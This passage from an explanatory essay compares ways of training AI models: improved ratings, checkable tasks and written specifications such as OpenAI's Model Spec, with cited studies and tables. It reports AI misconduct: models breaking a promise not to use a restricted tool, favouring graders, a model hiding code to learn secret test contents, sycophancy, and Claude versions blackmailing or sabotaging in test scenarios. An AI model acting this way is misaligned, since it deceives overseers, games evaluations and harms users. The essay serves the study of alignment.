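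Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports how often the model broke its promise.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

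In each case the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have looked like the better model on a test that appeared to reward honesty.

The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. The average grader gap was 86 points in a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

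This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. However, the tested versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the results come from one training run and mostly concern coding. The invented documents may also have favoured one party in ways the researchers did not notice. The study does not measure how often ChatGPT sides with a grader against its users, but it gives developers a reason to test what a model does when it believes the grader's criteria have changed.

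### Improving the measurement

Developers can respond to these problems by continuing to train on judgements but making them better. They can give raters the facts they lack, combine several reward models, and test separately for known faults. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. Such tests work well for faults that developers have anticipated.

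Reward-seeking limits what better tests can achieve. A model that works out what a test rewards can pass it and behave differently when nobody is grading, even if the grader is perfect. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model against bad behaviour may change only its beliefs about what earns a reward.

People still have to decide what raters should know, which faults to test for, and when to distrust a good result. On the last point, OpenAI has now committed to blocking a release because of its testers' impressions, even when user trials look good.

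### Training on tasks that a program can check

Another approach avoids ratings, and so any reward for flattery, by training only on tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. For the tenant's letter, a program could check that the amount is right and the cited ruling exists, which would catch the invented ruling that all five raters missed.

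Many valuable tasks, however, have no such check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

The evaluation group METR found a similar difference, as summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). AI models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks, but when they designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the same report, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is less well defined.

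These findings fit the idea that models improve most where developers can calculate a reward, but they do not prove it. Kapoor and colleagues focus mainly on how to measure whether AI can automate research, and neither they nor METR compared models that differed only in whether their training tasks were checkable. Open-ended tasks are also often longer and less familiar, which could explain part of the gap. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, so the gap may narrow.

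Models can also cheat on checkable tasks, because passing a set of tests is only evidence that a program works. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. Its cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated with the same testing software. The growing preference for the grader in o3 also appeared mainly in coding, where checks are easiest to write.

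With this approach, people still have to choose the checks, decide whether passing them is enough, and judge whatever no program can check. For example, a letter can state the right amount and cite a real ruling but still be too insulting to send.

### Writing the aim down

A third approach is to state the aim in words and use both ratings and tests to check whether a model meets it. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what matters to people and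 helping them pursue it.

OpenAI's new Model Spec rejects high ratings as the goal. A passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against the opposite mistake of privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. So if a tenant asks for an insulting letter, the model should say that the letter may backfire and let the tenant decide.

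A sentence like this expresses a distinction that a score from 1 to 5 cannot. But it does not specify how strong the warning should be, or how much risk to the tenant would justify a refusal. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and that many of the Spec's new examples have such obvious answers that they offer little guidance on difficult cases. Ranking the values would settle some conflicts but bring back the problems of strict priorities.

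Written principles also do not train a model by themselves. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, but no test before release enforced it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new version. When OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. That score is again a single number, and a person or program must judge whether each response complied.

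*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested ways to turn principles into behaviour. It used fictional situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 did these things.

| Additional training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
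| Similar examples that also explain the reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many examples with reasons | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The first set of examples already showed the right behaviour every time, so the improvement from 15% to 3% came from better explanations. The advice to users needed only 1/28 as much text as the larger set of examples with reasons, although the user, not the model, faced the dilemma in the advice conversations. It also produced the best overall result in a broader automated assessment. Training on situations similar to the test lowered the rate in the test but did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits.

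In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers also tried using Anthropic's RLHF reward model to choose the examples of good behaviour, but this worked even worse than having a language model check that Claude had resisted the temptation. They believe the reward model was a poor guide to appropriate behaviour in these situations. A reward model can therefore be useful for ordinary conversations and still fail to capture the principle its developers intended.

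These results support teaching reasons as well as actions, at least for the older Claude models in the experiments. They are weaker evidence that written principles can replace ratings. Language models wrote the training texts, and in the advice data Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution. Without that revision, the rate of misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%, so much of the benefit depended on how Claude interpreted the principles. The researchers also measured success with automated tests, which a reward-seeking model might recognise as tests.

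Written principles at least let people argue about the aim before anyone trains a model on it. People still have to decide whose principles to adopt, which examples express them correctly, and what to do when two principles conflict. In the tenant's letter, for example, being honest may mean admitting that the carpet is damaged, while following the tenant's intent may mean leaving that out.
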